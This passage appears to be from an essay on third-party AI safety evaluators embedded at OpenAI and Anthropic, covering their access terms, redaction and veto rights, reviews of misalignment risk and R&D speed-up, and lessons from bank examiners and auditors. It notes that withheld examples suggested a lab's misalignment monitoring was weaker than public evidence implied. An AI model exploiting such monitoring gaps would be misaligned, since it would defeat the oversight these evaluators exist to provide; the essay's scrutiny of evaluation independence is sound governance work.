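Altman's promise was broader than the program OpenAI announced. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might contain concerns that nobody put in a report.

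OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise but is still good news, because OpenAI did it voluntarily.

The rules on talking with employees could matter more than the missing messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

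If an engineer mentions that the monitoring software was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds there. If the records it can see don't cover that weekend, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. This reasonably protects OpenAI from rumors and careless remarks. But an engineer who wanted to warn Apollo would have to expect OpenAI to hear about the conversation, and OpenAI had fired Korbak over communications with METR only weeks earlier.

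Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement bars it from publishing any results about that model. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will learn least about the models where those risks arise. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the full report and can act on it. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce for the work, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee.

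As Mowshowitz observes, Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. This arrangement may be the quickest way to get a model fixed, but it adds little to what outsiders can verify.

### How confidential evidence changed METR's judgment

In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report concluding that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

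The evaluators became more worried about one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring, after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public. These examples suggested that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Someone with only the public evidence could have reached the same overall conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much, and that mistake would become more dangerous as the models grew more capable.

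The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They began it before METR's new access agreement and relied entirely on Anthropic's written report, so they could judge the report's arguments but not check them against the original logs. METR had also used written answers and interviews with key employees for a pilot review in 2025.

The October review was also covered by older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto right can still mislead readers, because they see only the reviews the company allows to be published. If evaluators write ten reviews, three of them harsh, and the company blocks two of the harsh ones, the public sees one harsh review in eight and concludes that the evaluators are rarely alarmed.

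METR had deeper access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's public report said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

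The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine a factor of 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to make somebody act, so this finding matters for how the lab divides responsibility.

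Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top and says METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is believable, because if AI really is doubling the speed of research, a description of how would be useful to competitors. Still, Anthropic's right to make narrow redactions ended up covering most of the important evidence.

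Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because METR has the right to disclose redactions, readers can at least learn how much they have to take on trust. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgment without revealing anything to competitors. If the two disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was ambiguous without seeing it.

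### Lessons from bank examiners and auditors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. US regulators keep resident examiners at the largest banks. Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, the bank can't choose who examines it, and the regulator can order the bank to make changes. The examiners' reports usually stay confidential, so the public learns less from them than from METR.

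METR is in almost the opposite position, since it can publish but can't order Anthropic to do anything, and it is there at Anthropic's invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, both for this reason and because METR is small and close to the people it examines. A month later, Anthropic announced terms that remove the veto over reports but give METR no power to stop a training run.

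Examiners can grow too friendly with a bank despite their legal powers. They spend years in its offices, rely on its staff for explanations, and may hope to work there one day. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia University reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found its supervisors too deferential to banks. Three years later, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a critical finding, which the New York Fed denied. As with OpenAI's three researchers, outsiders had to judge whether the dismissal was a personnel matter or a punishment when much of the evidence was not public.

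Financial auditors have a different weakness, since the company they audit pays them. To limit this conflict of interest, American law requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate off after five years, and an auditor must usually wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would also count as conflicted, and thinks many METR staff would fail that test if they were auditing Anthropic. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and lab employees, and it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff.

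METR receives free model access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. It could probably replace the credits, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's internal systems. If a lab could let its agreement with METR lapse, it could discourage reports it disliked even without the right to veto them.

METR's closeness to Anthropic hasn't obviously made it deferential so far. METR was blunt about Anthropic's evidence in its October review, and in its November review it questioned whether the company had already crossed its own threshold. But the six staff had been inside Anthropic for only weeks by then, and at banks this kind of deference develops over years.

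OpenAI's terms include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help if they are strict enough. Rotating staff would also help, but each replacement would have to learn the lab's systems from scratch, which is an example of Thompson's conflict between knowledge and independence. METR could instead have colleagues who have never worked at the lab write the final judgment from evidence the embedded team collects. METR's own confidentiality rules make this difficult because they restrict the most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who are also the most likely to have made friends at the lab.
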